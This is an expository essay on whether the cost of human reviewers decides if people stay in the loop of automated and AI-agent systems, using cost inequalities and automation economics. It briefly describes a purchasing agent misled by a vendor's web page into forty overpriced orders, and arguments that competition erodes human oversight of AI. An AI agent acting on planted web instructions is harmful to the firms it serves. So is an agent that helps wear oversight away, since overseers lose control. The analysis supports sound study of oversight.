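# Relative costs and whether humans stay in the loop of automated systems

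## What a human checkpoint is and when it pays for itself

A human checkpoint is a step in an automated process at which a person must review or approve the system's output, or be able to stop it. For example, a clerk confirms the amount that software read from an invoice before the payment is sent, or an engineer approves a command before a coding agent (an AI system that plans and carries out a task over many steps) runs it. The reviewer is the person at this step, whatever their job title.

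Many plans for safe automation depend on human checkpoints. The *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), from Singapore's media and digital technology regulator, IMDA, advises organizations to require human approval before an AI agent takes a high-stakes or irreversible action, such as permanently deleting data or making a payment. IMDA also acknowledges that continuous human monitoring is impractical when an organization runs many agents. Companies that build and use AI have made broader promises. In *"Humans in the loop" make AI work, for now* (2025), Axios collected assurances from executives at Salesforce, Docusign, Goldman Sachs and elsewhere that people would stay involved, but ended by suggesting that the promise might turn out to be a "placeholder". This raises the question of whether human checkpoints will last only as long as people cost less than the machines that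 could replace them.

### In, on and over the loop

"Human in the loop", the common name for these arrangements, covers several different jobs. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, trace the term to three fields. In aviation, the person must prevent unintended harm; in autonomous weapons, the person authorizes consequential actions; and in machine learning, people's responses become training data. Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase altogether, arguing that the loop metaphor hides what the person has to do and what difference it makes, and so makes a weakly supervised system look safe.

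Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D (2026), in *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI*, describe three more specific arrangements and how each tends to fail. The cost column below is inferred from how each arrangement works.

| Arrangement | What the person does | If the person does nothing | How labor cost grows | Usual failure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action | The action waits | With every case | Rubber-stamping under volume |
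| On the loop | Watches and steps in | The action goes ahead | With hours of operation | Fading vigilance, alert fatigue |
| Over the loop | Sets aims, reviews totals | The action goes ahead | Slowly | Harm to individuals surfaces late |

Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, replace the picture of a loop with a causal test: would the system still produce its output if the person did nothing? If it would not, the person is a gate. If it would, the person is a switch, able to redirect the process but unnecessary for running it. On a scale of automation that engineers have long used, the two sit one step apart. At level five the computer acts if the human approves, and at level six it acts unless the human vetoes within a set time. (Baum and Laux count periodic audits and limits set in advance as remote forms of being on the loop, where Darapaneni and colleagues would say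 over it.)

Whether a checkpoint is a gate or a switch makes a large difference to whether it survives. A firm that removes the reviewer from a gate halts its own output until it redesigns the process, while a firm that stops staffing a switch sees no change in output until something goes wrong.

Human review can therefore be withdrawn gradually. In the interviews behind *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026), almost all practitioners described being in the loop as today's default, and many expected to move to being on the loop. One, speaking of the energy industry, described building confidence in a system and then seeing how to "incrementally release the human". The exception was a defence case, where national law requires human responsibility for lethal decisions and so prevents the move however good the technology gets. A single product can also include the whole progression.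 CodeBuddy, a Tencent coding agent that IMDA uses as a case study, reads files without asking. It needs approval to edit them, which lasts until the end of the session, and approval to run shell commands, which can last for the rest of the project. While an approval lasts, the user is not asked again.

### Producing, checking and answering for the result

A person in an automated process may produce the output, check it, or answer for it if it turns out wrong. The clerk who once typed invoices into a ledger did all three. Automation can take over one of these tasks and leave the others to people. In *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026) expect firms to settle into a "sandwich" in which people decide what they want, machines carry it out, and people verify the result and accept liability for it.

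Checking a result and answering for it are easier to separate than the sandwich suggests. Darapaneni and colleagues imagine a lender whose agent proposes account freezes and other measures, with one employee reviewing about 300 proposals a day, or one every minute and a half or so in an eight-hour day. They argue that the employee's approval does not move legal accountability away from the lender, although no court has yet divided responsibility between a firm and its reviewer. They borrow the term "moral crumple zone" for a person in this position, who takes the blame for a failure without the information or authority to prevent it. Such a reviewer may keep the job for years while catching almost no errors.

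The distinction also limits what evidence from factories can show. A welding robot replaces a worker who produces something, so its adoption does not show whether cheap machines also displace the people who check or sign for the work.

### A strong claim and a weak one

In economics, factor prices are what firms pay for their inputs, which here are mainly labor, machines and computing. The strong form of the claim about checkpoints is that factor prices alone determine whether a human reviewer stays. Firms keep the reviewer only while a machine able to do the same job would cost more. The weak form is that cost is one influence among several, alongside error rates, stakes and law. On this view, more expensive reviewers mean fewer checkpoints, other things equal, but some checkpoints remain despite a large price gap and others disappear without one.

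The weak claim is about an elasticity, the percentage change in one quantity that follows a one percent change in another. If a 1% rise in reviewers' wages led firms to buy 0.5% fewer hours of review, the elasticity would be −0.5. Any figure reliably below zero supports the weak claim. The strong claim needs much more support, and a set of checkpoints that remained for years after a cheaper machine became available, with no sign of being removed, would refute it.

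A firm can pay for a human check, pay for a machine check (a test, a classifier or a second AI model that does the reviewer's job), or run no check and accept the errors. Comparing only human and machine checks leaves out the last option, which costs nothing at the time and competes with both.

### The keep-or-drop rule

A profit-seeking firm keeps the reviewer if

w × t < p × d × L

where w is the reviewer's hourly wage, t the time spent on each case in hours, p the system's error rate, d the detection rate (the share of errors the reviewer catches) and L the loss from one missed error. The left side is the price of the check and the right side is the loss it prevents. Without a reviewer the firm expects to lose p × L per case. With one it pays w × t and still loses p × (1 − d) × L to the errors that slip past, so reviewing lowers the total exactly when the inequality holds. Lonkar (2026),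 in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, proves the same condition in other symbols for figures that software reads off bank statements and invoices.

A reviewer who earns $30 an hour and spends three minutes on each case costs $1.50 per check. If the system gets 2% of cases wrong, the reviewer catches 60% of those errors, and a missed error costs $200, each check saves an average of 0.02 × 0.6 × $200, or $2.40, so the reviewer is worth keeping. If the system's error rate falls to 0.5%, each check saves only 60 cents and the reviewer is no longer worth the cost, even though wages are the same and no machine has taken over the reviewing.

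Suppose instead that errors stay at 2% but the firm first runs a machine check that costs five cents and removes half of them. The reviewer now faces a 1% error rate and adds $1.20. At $30 an hour the reviewer goes. At $12 an hour the same three minutes cost 60 cents, and the reviewer stays. Adding the cost of checking to the expected loss from missed errors gives the firm's full bill per case:

| What the firm does (2% errors, $200 loss) | Reviewer at $30 an hour | Reviewer at $12 an hour |
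|---|---|---|
| No check | $4.00 | $4.00 |
| Human check only | $3.10 | $2.20 |
| Machine check only | $2.05 | $2.05 |
| Machine check, then human check | $2.35 | $1.45 |

The $12 column poses a problem for the strong claim. In that column, the reviewer costs twelve times as much per case as the machine but is still worth keeping, because the reviewer catches errors the machine misses. The wage does matter, since after the machine check the reviewer is worth keeping only up to $24 an hour. A bank with hundreds of checkpoints, each with different stakes, would drop a few at a time as wages rose, so an all-or-nothing rule at each checkpoint can produce a smooth elasticity across the bank.

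These sums assume that the two checks miss errors independently, so the reviewer still catches 60% of the errors the machine missed. If both tend to miss the same plausible-looking mistakes, the reviewer is worth less. If the reviewer caught only 30% of the remaining errors, the second check would add 60 cents and only just cover the $12 wage.

The reasoning is much older than AI. The statistician W. Edwards Deming told factories to inspect every incoming part if the share of defective ones exceeds the cost of an inspection divided by the cost of a later failure, and otherwise to inspect none. SPC for Excel's *Inspecting Supplier Material* (2005) retells two of his cases. A television maker spent 30 cents testing each circuit to avoid a $30 repair, which saves money only if more than one circuit in a hundred is bad. Only 15 in 100,000 were bad, and the company was wasting $17.76 on every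 set. A department store could check a transaction for 25 cents, and a mistake cost $500 to correct later. One transaction in a thousand was wrong, twice the break-even rate, so checking all of them was right.

Deming's rule is the special case in which inspection catches every defect. It also requires a stable process, and Deming wanted even firms that stopped inspecting to keep sampling enough to know it remained stable. He hoped that better processes would make full inspection unnecessary, but the arithmetic does not guarantee that errors will become rare enough. In several of the manufacturing cases Papadakis examined in 1985, they were still too common after a long time, and full inspection remained necessary indefinitely.

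### What the firm has to estimate

The rule is hard to apply because most of its terms are uncertain or change. The error rate is the clearest example. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) considers a task where finding an error takes five minutes on average, repairing it takes ten, and missing it wastes ten hours. Checking stops saving time once fewer than about 0.85% of drafts are wrong. To show with 95% confidence that the system is that good, and so justify dropping its reviewers, the firm would first have to audit 352 drafts and find no errors.

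A firm that skips this step relies on a belief about the error rate that may be wrong. Lijo tested the effect on an AI reviewer checking drafts against company filings. When the instructions gave the true error rate, the reviewer checked either everything or nothing and switched near the break-even point, much as Deming would have advised. When the instructions gave a tenth of the true rate, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief, and a wrong figure got through in 22.5% of briefs instead of none. The experiment involved one model and no people, but any manager who trusts a vendor's accuracy figure could make the same mistake.

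Review can take much longer than the three minutes in the earlier example. In OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025), a test of AI models on professional tasks, experts took an average of 109 minutes to assess one deliverable, at a cost of about $86. If 2% of deliverables contain errors and reviewers catch 60% of them, an $86 check pays for itself only when a missed error costs more than about $7,200. *The Checking Problem* (2026) finds that a tool pays for itself even if people review everything, provided that checking costs much less than producing, as in pulling fields out of documents. It finds no such benefit when checking takes nearly as much effort as deciding, so a firm doing that kind of work can give up either the tool or the check.

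The loss per error is not fixed either, since an agent can repeat a mistake until someone notices. Darapaneni and colleagues describe a purchasing agent that is misled by a vendor's web page and places forty overpriced orders before the monthly review. When their model includes errors that spread this way, some review is worthwhile even where the harm from a single action is less than the cost of reviewing it. With harm at roughly a third of the review cost, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions. They chose the numbers for illustration, but it is plausible that errors of this kind justify keeping some human reviewers.

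Two other factors weaken the firm's financial case for a reviewer. Detection depends on the reviewer's attention, which the firm may have to pay extra to maintain. L also covers only the firm's own losses, so it includes harm to customers or bystanders only to the extent that the firm loses money through lawsuits, fines or lost business.

### Four views of what decides

There are four views on which part of this calculation will matter most. The first is that price will, because machine checks get cheaper while wages do not, so machine checks eventually become the better value. The second is that the last errors will keep people in place. *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* (2026) supports this view, because moving a system from good to near-perfect can cost far more than it saves, and a firm does better to leave the remaining errors to a person. Third, Catalini and colleagues expect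 checking to become scarce and firms to skip it, since a firm can profit from releasing unchecked output while others carry the risk. The fourth view is that law and liability will keep some checkpoints regardless of the calculation, and Darapaneni and colleagues treat certain decisions about people as requiring review at any cost. These views differ on whether a machine check catches the errors a person would catch, how fast the cost of removing the last errors falls, who pays when an error gets through, and whether a legal duty to review leads to actual checking or only a signature.

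## The view that people stay only while they are cheaper

The price view applies a standard model of automation to the job of checking. Economists often describe production as a list of tasks, each of which a firm can give to a worker or to a machine. Joseph Zeira built a theory of growth on this idea in 1998, and Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo developed it further in 2018. In its simplest form, the firm gives a task to the machine when

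c < w × t

where c is the machine's cost per unit of output, w is the hourly wage and t is the time a worker needs for one unit, in hours. A worker can keep a task despite a high wage by being fast, and a machine can win one despite being slow if it costs little enough to run.

In practice the switch is less abrupt. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) uses a version of the model in which each further task is harder to automate than the one before. A firm stops automating when the saving on the next task no longer covers the cost of integrating the machine, so people keep some of the work even though the machine itself is cheaper. A human reviewer could therefore stay on after a cheaper machine check becomes available without contradicting the price view. But testing the view requires a figure for this integration cost. Without one, its defenders could explain any remaining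 human checkpoint by saying that it must have been expensive to replace.

### Reviewing as one more task

The inequality applies to checking things as well as making them. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, imagines a company whose tax software updates its own advice when the tax code changes. The board must decide whether human tax specialists should check the updates. Fagan thinks that once the software outperforms the specialists, directors could fulfill their duties without them and would only need to make sure the software was still better, perhaps just by keeping it up to date. He argues that people will remain essential as long as they are "superior, or at least competitive" at particular tasks, including monitoring. A practitioner interviewed for *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* similarly expects AI to take over much of the routine assurance work, leaving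 people to define the product.

Fagan points out that nobody expects an accountant to verify a pocket calculator's sums by hand. But accountants stopped checking because calculators almost never make errors, and no cheaper machine had to take over the checking first.

The unit of reviewing is also unclear. In the previous section's example, the $30 reviewer cost $125 per error caught and the five-cent machine check only $5, yet a $12 reviewer was still worth keeping to review after the machine. The simple inequality is enough to decide whether to keep the reviewer only when the machine catches every error the reviewer would.

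Defenders of the price view can reply that machine checks will improve, leaving fewer and fewer errors for the reviewer to find. The table below uses the same figures as before, including a loss of $200 per missed error and a reviewer who catches 60% of the errors the machine misses.

| Errors the machine check catches | What the reviewer then saves per case | Highest hourly wage worth paying |
|---|---|---|
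| 50% | $1.20 | $24.00 |
| 80% | $0.48 | $9.60 |
| 90% | $0.24 | $4.80 |
| 95% | $0.12 | $2.40 |

This is a strong argument because even an imperfect machine check can reduce the value of a human reviewer's work below the lowest wage anyone will accept. But the result depends on how much a missed error costs. At $20,000 per missed error, a reviewer who works after a machine check that catches 95% of errors is still worth $240 an hour.

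### What competition adds

A firm that kept its reviewers anyway might not survive. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue that people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state step by step, without a sudden takeover by AI. They expect AI systems to become better and faster than people at decisions about investment and supply chains, which would put companies with strict human oversight at "a significant competitive disadvantage". AI is also easier to scale, because a firm can copy a trained system for the price of the computing it uses, while a human expert takes years to train. Employers must pay workers minimum wages, make social contributions and meet safety standards, and AI carries few equivalent costs. Kulveit and colleagues also doubt that close oversight would preserve much human influence, since AI work is likely to be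 too fast, large and complex for people to follow.

In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*, Critch (2021) makes the argument through a story about a "production web" of automated companies. Software that recommends business decisions spreads until managers have automated most of their own jobs. Companies that hold back fall behind because their rivals negotiate and close deals faster, and within a few years software and robots replace the human workers at most companies in the web. In another version, engineers automate their jobs before managers do, with the same result. Critch compares competition to a control loop that keeps eliminating slower processes, regardless of which jobs or companies automate first. In one variant, governments face the same pressure, and countries with strict rules either loosen them or fall behind.

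Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, imagines how the change might happen inside a firm. At first, people carefully check what the AI produces. After months or years without a correction, "oversight will be removed in the name of efficiency". This too is a hypothetical story, but his argument from natural selection gives it some support. If companies differ in how much they delegate to AI, and those that delegate more grow faster, delegation will spread even if most managers would rather keep their reviewers. However, a long record without corrections is weaker evidence of reliability than the managers in the story assume, because a careless reviewer of an unreliable system would also produce one.

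Gwern's essay *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* bases its argument about speed on Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. The law says that speeding up one step of a process helps less as the remaining steps take up more of the total time. If a person accounts for half the delay in a trading system's decisions, improving the software can at most double the system's speed.

By the same law, a reviewer slows the process proportionally more as the machine gets faster, even if the reviewer's wage and pace stay the same. Suppose a reviewer needs three minutes to check a piece of work. If the agent needs 27 minutes to do the work, removing the reviewer saves a tenth of the total time. If the agent needs only three minutes, removing the reviewer halves the time, and if it needs 20 seconds, the process becomes ten times as fast.

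Delay therefore belongs in the keep-or-drop rule as a cost of its own. The firm keeps the reviewer if

w × t + v × T < p × d × L

where T is how long the output waits for approval, in hours, and v is what an hour's wait costs the firm. As before, p is the error rate, d the detection rate and L the loss from a missed error. In the original example each check prevented $2.40 of losses. If the output waits only for the three-minute review itself, and waiting costs more than $48 an hour, the firm would do better without the reviewer even if the reviewer worked for nothing.

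Delay often does little harm, however. A firm with a backlog of invoices can hire more reviewers to work in parallel, which makes the problem one of wage costs again rather than speed. The speed argument applies fully only where each case is urgent, as in trading, or where an agent cannot take its next step until someone approves the last one.

Gwern also gives a reason that concerns neither price nor speed, which is that people make mistakes. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, the human partners at first contributed a lot by choosing among the programs' suggestions. From around 2007, however, human mistakes increasingly decided games, some as trivial as a misclick. *An Economy of AI Agents* (Hadfield and Koh, 2025) describes a more general model by the economist Zhong, in which each participant in a chain of decisions may correct an error or introduce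 a new one. Those with the highest ratio of corrections to new errors should decide last. Hadfield and Koh think this probably means people at present, but see "nothing inevitable" about it. If a reviewer spoils as many good outputs as they fix bad ones, lowering their wage would not make them worth keeping.

The case from competition therefore combines several kinds of premise:

| Premise | What it concerns | Would the pressure remain if reviewers cost nothing? |
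|---|---|---|
| Machines do the same work for less | Price | No |
| Employing people brings taxes and rules that AI avoids | Price | No |
| Firms can copy AI systems but must train each person | Price and speed | In part |
| Approval delays each decision | Speed | Yes |
| AI work is too fast and complex for people to follow | Speed and accuracy | Yes |
| People introduce more errors than they correct | Accuracy | Yes |

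Only the premises about price support the strong claim that the prices of labor and capital alone determine whether people stay in the loop. Someone who expects reviewers to disappear because they are slow is making a different claim, and neither low wages nor subsidies would keep those reviewers in place.

Competition also favors the firm with the lowest total cost, which may not be the one with the fewest reviewers. In the earlier example with $12 reviewers, the total cost per case was $1.45 with a machine check followed by a human check and $2.05 with the machine check alone, so a firm that used only the machine check should lose to one that used both. But this holds only if the losses from missed errors come soon and fall on the firm that caused them. If missed errors lead to one disaster every twenty years, a firm without reviewers can undercut its rivals for a long time before one happens.

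The companies that develop the most advanced AI are a useful case because they compete intensely and use many agents. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) estimates from Anthropic's voluntary reporting that Anthropic's staff review about 0.0001% of AI agent activity, or less. Monitoring systems flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, or one or two in every thousand, and people read about 50 of those flagged. OpenAI's reporting implies that between 0.001% and 0.01% of its internal agents' coding sessions were sent for review.

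Anthropic's figures imply 50 to 100 million transcripts a week. At three minutes each, reading them all would take roughly 60,000 to 125,000 full-time reviewers and cost $75 million to $150 million a week at $30 an hour. Machine checks at five cents each would cost $2.5 million to $5 million a week. This gap fits the price view, but it does not show that cheaper machines displaced people who once read everything, since much of this activity probably would not exist if people had to read it.

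### Whether falling wages would keep people in place

If automation puts people out of work, more of them will compete for the remaining jobs and wages may fall, which makes people worth keeping for longer. Acemoglu and Restrepo included this effect, which slows automation, in their 2018 model. People might therefore stay even if the decision depends on price.

Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine how strong the brake is. In their model, N identical firms each choose how many tasks to automate. Automating a task saves W − c, where W is the wage for that task. It also costs the industry some sales, because workers who lose their jobs buy less. The lost sales per task are λ(1 − η)W, where λ is the share of income that workers spend on the industry's products and η is the share of lost pay that new jobs or benefits replace. Since the firms share the market equally, the one that automates bears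 only 1/N of this loss. It finds automation worthwhile when the number of firms exceeds

N* = λ(1 − η)W / (W − c)

In their Proposition 9, wages fall as automation spreads but stay above c. Automation then becomes less attractive and the threshold N* rises, because the saving shrinks proportionally faster than the lost sales do. But if there are still more firms than N*, they automate more than would be best for their combined profits, because each firm's rivals still bear most of the sales lost when it automates.

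A worked example shows how much the brake can slow automation. It uses one of the paper's illustrative settings, with λ = 0.5, η = 0.3 and a machine cost of 30 against a starting wage of 100. It adds two illustrative assumptions, that there are ten firms and that the cost of integrating the next task rises from zero to 100 as a firm goes from no automation to full automation.

| Wage per task | Saving per automated task | Share of tasks each firm automates |
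|---|---|---|
| 100 | 70 | 67% |
| 70 | 40 | 38% |
| 50 | 20 | 18% |
| 35 | 5 | 4% |
| 31 | 1 | None |

Halving the wage cuts automation by almost three quarters, and stopping it completely takes a 69% fall. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas call this a "Pyrrhic resolution", because workers would keep their jobs for little more than the cost of the machines that could replace them. Automation alone could not push wages that low in the model, since wages fall only because firms automate. If every firm stopped, wages would recover and automation would be profitable again. Wages and automation instead settle at a level where machines do some tasks and people do the rest for less money.

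Some human reviewing could continue indefinitely under those conditions. People who used to produce things might apply for reviewing jobs, which would lower reviewers' pay even before any machine could do the reviewing.

How low that pay would have to go depends on the cost of computing. *We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) studies an economy with artificial general intelligence, defined as the ability to do all economically valuable work given enough computing power, or compute. The supply of compute keeps growing but is always finite, so using it for one job means giving up another. In the long run, a person's pay for a unit of work cannot exceed the amount of compute needed to replicate that work multiplied by the value of what each unit of compute could produce elsewhere.

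Suppose a machine can check a case as well as a human reviewer for five cents of compute. A reviewer who handles 20 cases an hour can then earn no more than $1 an hour before the machine becomes cheaper. That is far below the legal minimum wage in most rich countries, and the job will disappear before pay falls that far. If the check needs $2 of compute, perhaps because several models have to work through each case at length, the limit rises to $40 an hour, and a reviewer paid $30 is still cheaper. Heavy demand for compute from other industries would therefore protect reviewers by making machine checks more expensive.

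Restrepo divides work into bottleneck work and supplementary work. Growth requires ever more bottleneck work, unless the price of that work rises without limit. The economy eventually automates all of it, though people may keep doing some alongside the machines. Growth does not depend on supplementary work, and some of it may stay entirely human because so many people are available to do it that their wages are too low to justify using compute to replace them.

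He suggests that decision-making is a bottleneck and that judicial work is possibly supplementary, and reviewing resembles both. Which one it is may depend on whether outputs have to wait for approval. If every output does, reviewing is a bottleneck because it must grow as fast as output. A fixed program of audits doesn't have to grow, and humans could keep doing it. Even where approval is required, the number of human reviewers might hold steady while they do a shrinking share of the reviewing.

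Restrepo also gives a reason to doubt that reviewers will become cheap. He proves that total wages never fall below their level before artificial general intelligence. If they did, workers could set up a separate economy without AI and produce and earn as much as they used to. The proof assumes that labor and compute are the only scarce resources. It covers workers as a whole, so people with a particular skill can still earn much less than before. If average pay doesn't fall, firms will find cheap reviewers only among people whose skills are worth little elsewhere.

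Wages also matter less if compute is plentiful but no good enough algorithm exists yet. In that case, Restrepo expects firms to automate each task as soon as it becomes possible, and pay for a skill to drop suddenly when the last task that uses it is automated. A reviewer would then keep the job and a good wage until a machine could check the work well enough. People would still stay only while they were cheaper, but the date of their replacement would depend on research progress, and wages would be of little use in predicting it.

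### What a reviewer kept for being cheap would do

A firm can make human review cheaper by paying less per hour or by allowing less time per case. A reviewer paid $30 an hour who spends 72 seconds on each case costs the same per case as one paid $12 an hour who spends three minutes. To match a machine check that costs five cents, the $30 reviewer would have to finish each case in six seconds.

The shorter review can save the firm more money even if it catches fewer errors. In the original example, with no machine check, the three-minute review saved the firm 90 cents a case after wages. Cutting it to 72 seconds leaves the firm better off as long as the detection rate, previously 60%, stays above 37.5%. The firm would have kept the checkpoint and made a sensible decision about cost, but more than a third of the errors the reviewer used to catch could now get through. Counting checkpoints may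 therefore understate how much price affects oversight.

Reviewers can make this shift without the firm telling them to. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) treats skimming a code change as a "cost-benefit decision", because reading every changed branch, working out what the code should do and running the tests takes far more work than clicking approve. It cites a report that Stripe's coding agents produce more than 1,300 changes to production software a week, and notes that this number doesn't measure how closely anyone reviews them.

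Low pay may make the problem worse over time. Kulveit and colleagues expect firms and workers to invest less in skills they think AI will soon replace. Poorly paid reviewers with less training would know less about the work they check and catch fewer errors, so their work would be worth even less to employers.

### Where checkpoints should disappear first

If firms keep people only while they are cheaper, they should remove human checkpoints first where wages are high and checks are slow, and last where labor is cheap. A specialist who earns $60 an hour and needs half an hour per case costs $30 per case, while a clerk who earns $6 an hour and needs one minute costs ten cents. An equally good machine check that costs a dollar would replace the specialist but not the clerk.

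"Slow" here has to mean slow for people but easy for machines. When compute is the limiting factor in Restrepo's model, the first tasks to be automated are those that need the least compute per hour of human work. Searching a long contract for one missing clause should therefore be automated before a five-minute judgment that takes a machine a lot of compute.

The rival views predict different patterns. If people stay because of the last errors the software makes, human checkpoints should survive wherever those errors are hard to remove, even at high wages. If firms skip checking as it becomes scarce, human checks should disappear without machine checks replacing them. If the law determines where people stay, checkpoints should match legal duties. A good test would compare two offices of one bank that run the same software under the same rules but pay different wages. If the price view is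 right, the office with higher wages should have fewer human approvals, and the number should fall further if wages rise while the software's error rate stays the same.

Comparing different occupations would be less informative, because well-paid reviewers usually check work with higher stakes. A surgeon's time costs more than a clerk's, but the errors a surgeon might catch are also more serious. Urgent decisions are poor evidence too, since firms might remove human reviewers from them for speed even if the reviewers' labor were free.

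Comparing countries is also difficult because a firm in Zurich can send on-screen approvals to reviewers in Manila. For that work, the relevant wage is that of the cheapest competent reviewer the firm can reach. The prediction about countries therefore applies mainly to checks that someone must make in person or that cannot legally leave the country. High local wages might also have a slower effect by giving firms a reason to develop better machine checks, which economists call induced innovation.

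## The view that the last errors are too costly to automate

A system that is right 99% of the time may cost far more to build than one that is right 90% of the time. The price view leaves out this difference because it compares a person with a machine that can do the same job. If the more accurate system costs too much, a firm might do best to automate the easy part of a job and pay people for the rest, which is known as partial automation. Replacing those people would stay expensive for as long as eliminating the last errors did.

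*Economics of Human and AI Collaboration* develops this argument in detail. It models computer vision, which is software that interprets images, because researchers have good data on what accuracy costs in that field.

### What more accuracy costs

A firm in the model starts with a general image model and fine-tunes it, which means training it further on examples from the firm's own work. It can buy accuracy with more training examples, more training steps or a larger model. To measure how much each of these helps, the researchers fine-tuned an image model in 80 configurations, on tasks with between two and 500 categories, and fitted a curve to 4,000 observations. For a given number of categories the curve is

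U = k × (α/examples^a + β/steps^b + σ/size^c + G)

where U is the uncertainty that remains after the model has given its answer (technically its cross-entropy loss) and the other letters are constants estimated from the experiments.

Each of the three fractions shrinks ever more slowly as its input grows. With 500 categories, a is 0.44 and c is 0.36, so halving the first fraction takes nearly five times as many examples, and halving the third takes a model almost seven times as large. Each further halving multiplies the requirement by the same factor, so each cut in uncertainty takes a larger increase in examples or model size than the last.

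### From accuracy to saved working time

To compare this cost with wages, the model has to convert accuracy into working time. It uses entropy, a measure of uncertainty from information theory that is roughly the number of yes-or-no questions needed to reach an answer. Identifying an animal from 500 equally likely species takes about nine questions. If software narrows the choice to five equally likely species, a little over two questions remain, so the software has done about 74% of the work.

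More precisely, the share of visual work that the machine saves is

r = (H_task − H_AI) / (H_task − H_req)

where H_task is the uncertainty at the start, H_AI is what remains after the machine has finished, and H_req is what remains after a typical worker has finished, since workers make mistakes too. When r is one, the machine has fully automated the visual work. When r is between zero and one, a person does the rest.

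Support for this step comes from psychology experiments in the 1950s, which found that the time people take to choose among options rises linearly with entropy, and from later studies that found similar patterns in reading. The relationship may not hold as well in office and field work. A zoologist who receives a list of five species may still have to study the whole photograph, and may wonder whether the right species is on the list. The model leaves out this extra time, so it probably underestimates the cost of partial automation.

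The fitted curve gives these savings for two sizes of system:

| Task | Work saved by the smaller system | Work saved by the larger system |
|---|---|---|
| Two categories | 80.4% | 91.1% |
| 500 categories | 35.1% | 75.1% |

The larger system uses four times as many examples. It also uses a hundred times as much computation, because training computation grows with both steps and size. On the simple task, this improves performance by less than 11 percentage points.

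### Why the cheapest mix is often in the middle

The firm chooses the option with the lowest total cost, which with AI is

W × (1 − δ × r) + C

where W is the labor bill without AI, δ is the share of the task that is visual, and C is the cost of building and running the system. Each extra point of r saves the same amount in wages, but C rises faster and faster. If the next point starts to cost more than it saves before r reaches one, the firm should stop there and let people do the rest. And if the fixed cost of a system is more than the firm could ever save, it should not start.

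The figures below are illustrative. They use the savings for the 500-category task and treat the task as entirely visual. The engineering cost of $3.5 million over five years is roughly the study's own figure. The other costs are invented: $0.3 million for the smaller system, $1.5 million for the larger one and $8 million for one as accurate as a worker.

| Labor bill without AI, over five years | Total with smaller system | Total with larger system | Total with full automation | Cheapest choice |
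|---|---|---|---|---|
| $4 million | $6.4 million | $6.0 million | $11.5 million | No automation |
| $10 million | $10.3 million | $7.5 million | $11.5 million | Larger system, with people doing a quarter of the work |
| $100 million | $68.7 million | $29.9 million | $11.5 million | Full automation |

In the middle row, full automation would save another $2.5 million in wages but cost another $6.5 million. People therefore keep a quarter of the work, even though the machine does the other three quarters much more cheaply.

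The firm's choice still depends on wages. If the $10 million labor bill reflects pay of $30 an hour, the firm would make the same choice at any wage between about $20 and $78, but at higher wages it would automate everything. (The choice changes in jumps because the example has only three systems. In the full model, accuracy varies continuously, so any wage increase within the range of partial automation shifts a little more work to the machine.) The last-errors view therefore also depends on relative cost. It can explain why people remain across a wide range of wages, but it gives no reason to expect them to remain however high wages rise.

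### How much work the last errors protect

The study next estimates what US firms would choose. It covers 420 visual tasks in 263 occupations, taken from a federal database of jobs. In 2023, 3,778 people familiar with these occupations answered questions about the tasks, including how often workers make mistakes. Their answers set the standard a machine must meet for full automation. OpenAI's GPT-4o estimated how many separate classifications each task involves, how many categories each classification has and how much of the task is visual. Five researchers reviewed those estimates.

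If every firm had to build its own systems, automation would be worthwhile for about 11% of the pay for this visual work, with 2.4% fully automated and 8.4% partially automated. More than 99.99% of firms would automate nothing, because most firms are small.

These results suggest that partial automation is common among the tasks worth automating, but that the cost of the last errors keeps little work with people. Most of the other 89% stays with people because the engineering would cost more than a single firm could save. The cost of the last errors explains only the work people still do within partly automated tasks. When whole industry groups share systems, the systems do 93.4% of the work in those tasks on average. If the same were true of single firms, the cost of the last errors would preserve only about 0.6% of the pay in question.

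An earlier study by some of the same researchers, *Beyond AI Exposure* (Svanberg, Li and colleagues, 2024), had already pointed to fixed costs. It considered only two options for firms, a worker or an equally accurate machine. In its example, a bakery's five bakers spend about 6% of their time checking ingredients by eye. Automating those checks would save $14,000 a year, far less than a vision system costs. Across the economy, the study found that tasks accounting for 23% of pay for visual work would be worth automating at firm level. Even with free data, free computing and a small engineering team, the figure rose only to 49%. Brookings' *The last mile problem in AI* describes this expense as the "last mile" of customizing a general model for a particular firm's work.

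The newer study finds less worth automating than the older one (11% compared with 23%), even though it gives firms an additional option, probably because the two make different assumptions. For example, the newer study assumes that firms retrain their systems six times a year instead of once, and it excludes the parts of each task that don't depend on sight. The lower figure therefore doesn't show that automation became less attractive between the two studies.

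The evidence is also thin at the accuracies that matter most to this view. Svanberg and colleagues had no cost data above 95% accuracy and had to extrapolate for about 40% of the tasks. The newer study ran its own experiments but does not claim that the curve holds far outside the range it tested.

### Sharing one system among many firms

The human share of the work nearly disappears when firms use common systems. In *Economics of Human and AI Collaboration*, the automated share of pay rises from about 11% to 96.7% when each industry group can use common systems. It reaches 99.6% when the whole economy uses one system per task. Nearly all of that is full automation, and people keep less than 1%. Removing the last errors costs as much as before, but that cost is now small compared with the wages saved, as in the bottom row of the illustration. This result is hard to reconcile with the paper's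 conclusion that partial automation is often the long-run outcome.

However, Svanberg and colleagues doubt that an outside provider could win more than a fraction of a market, because selling to many firms is expensive and some firms will not release the data needed for training. One manufacturer they studied wanted software to recognize its own industrial parts in customers' photographs. A provider of general models would probably not have enough pictures of them.

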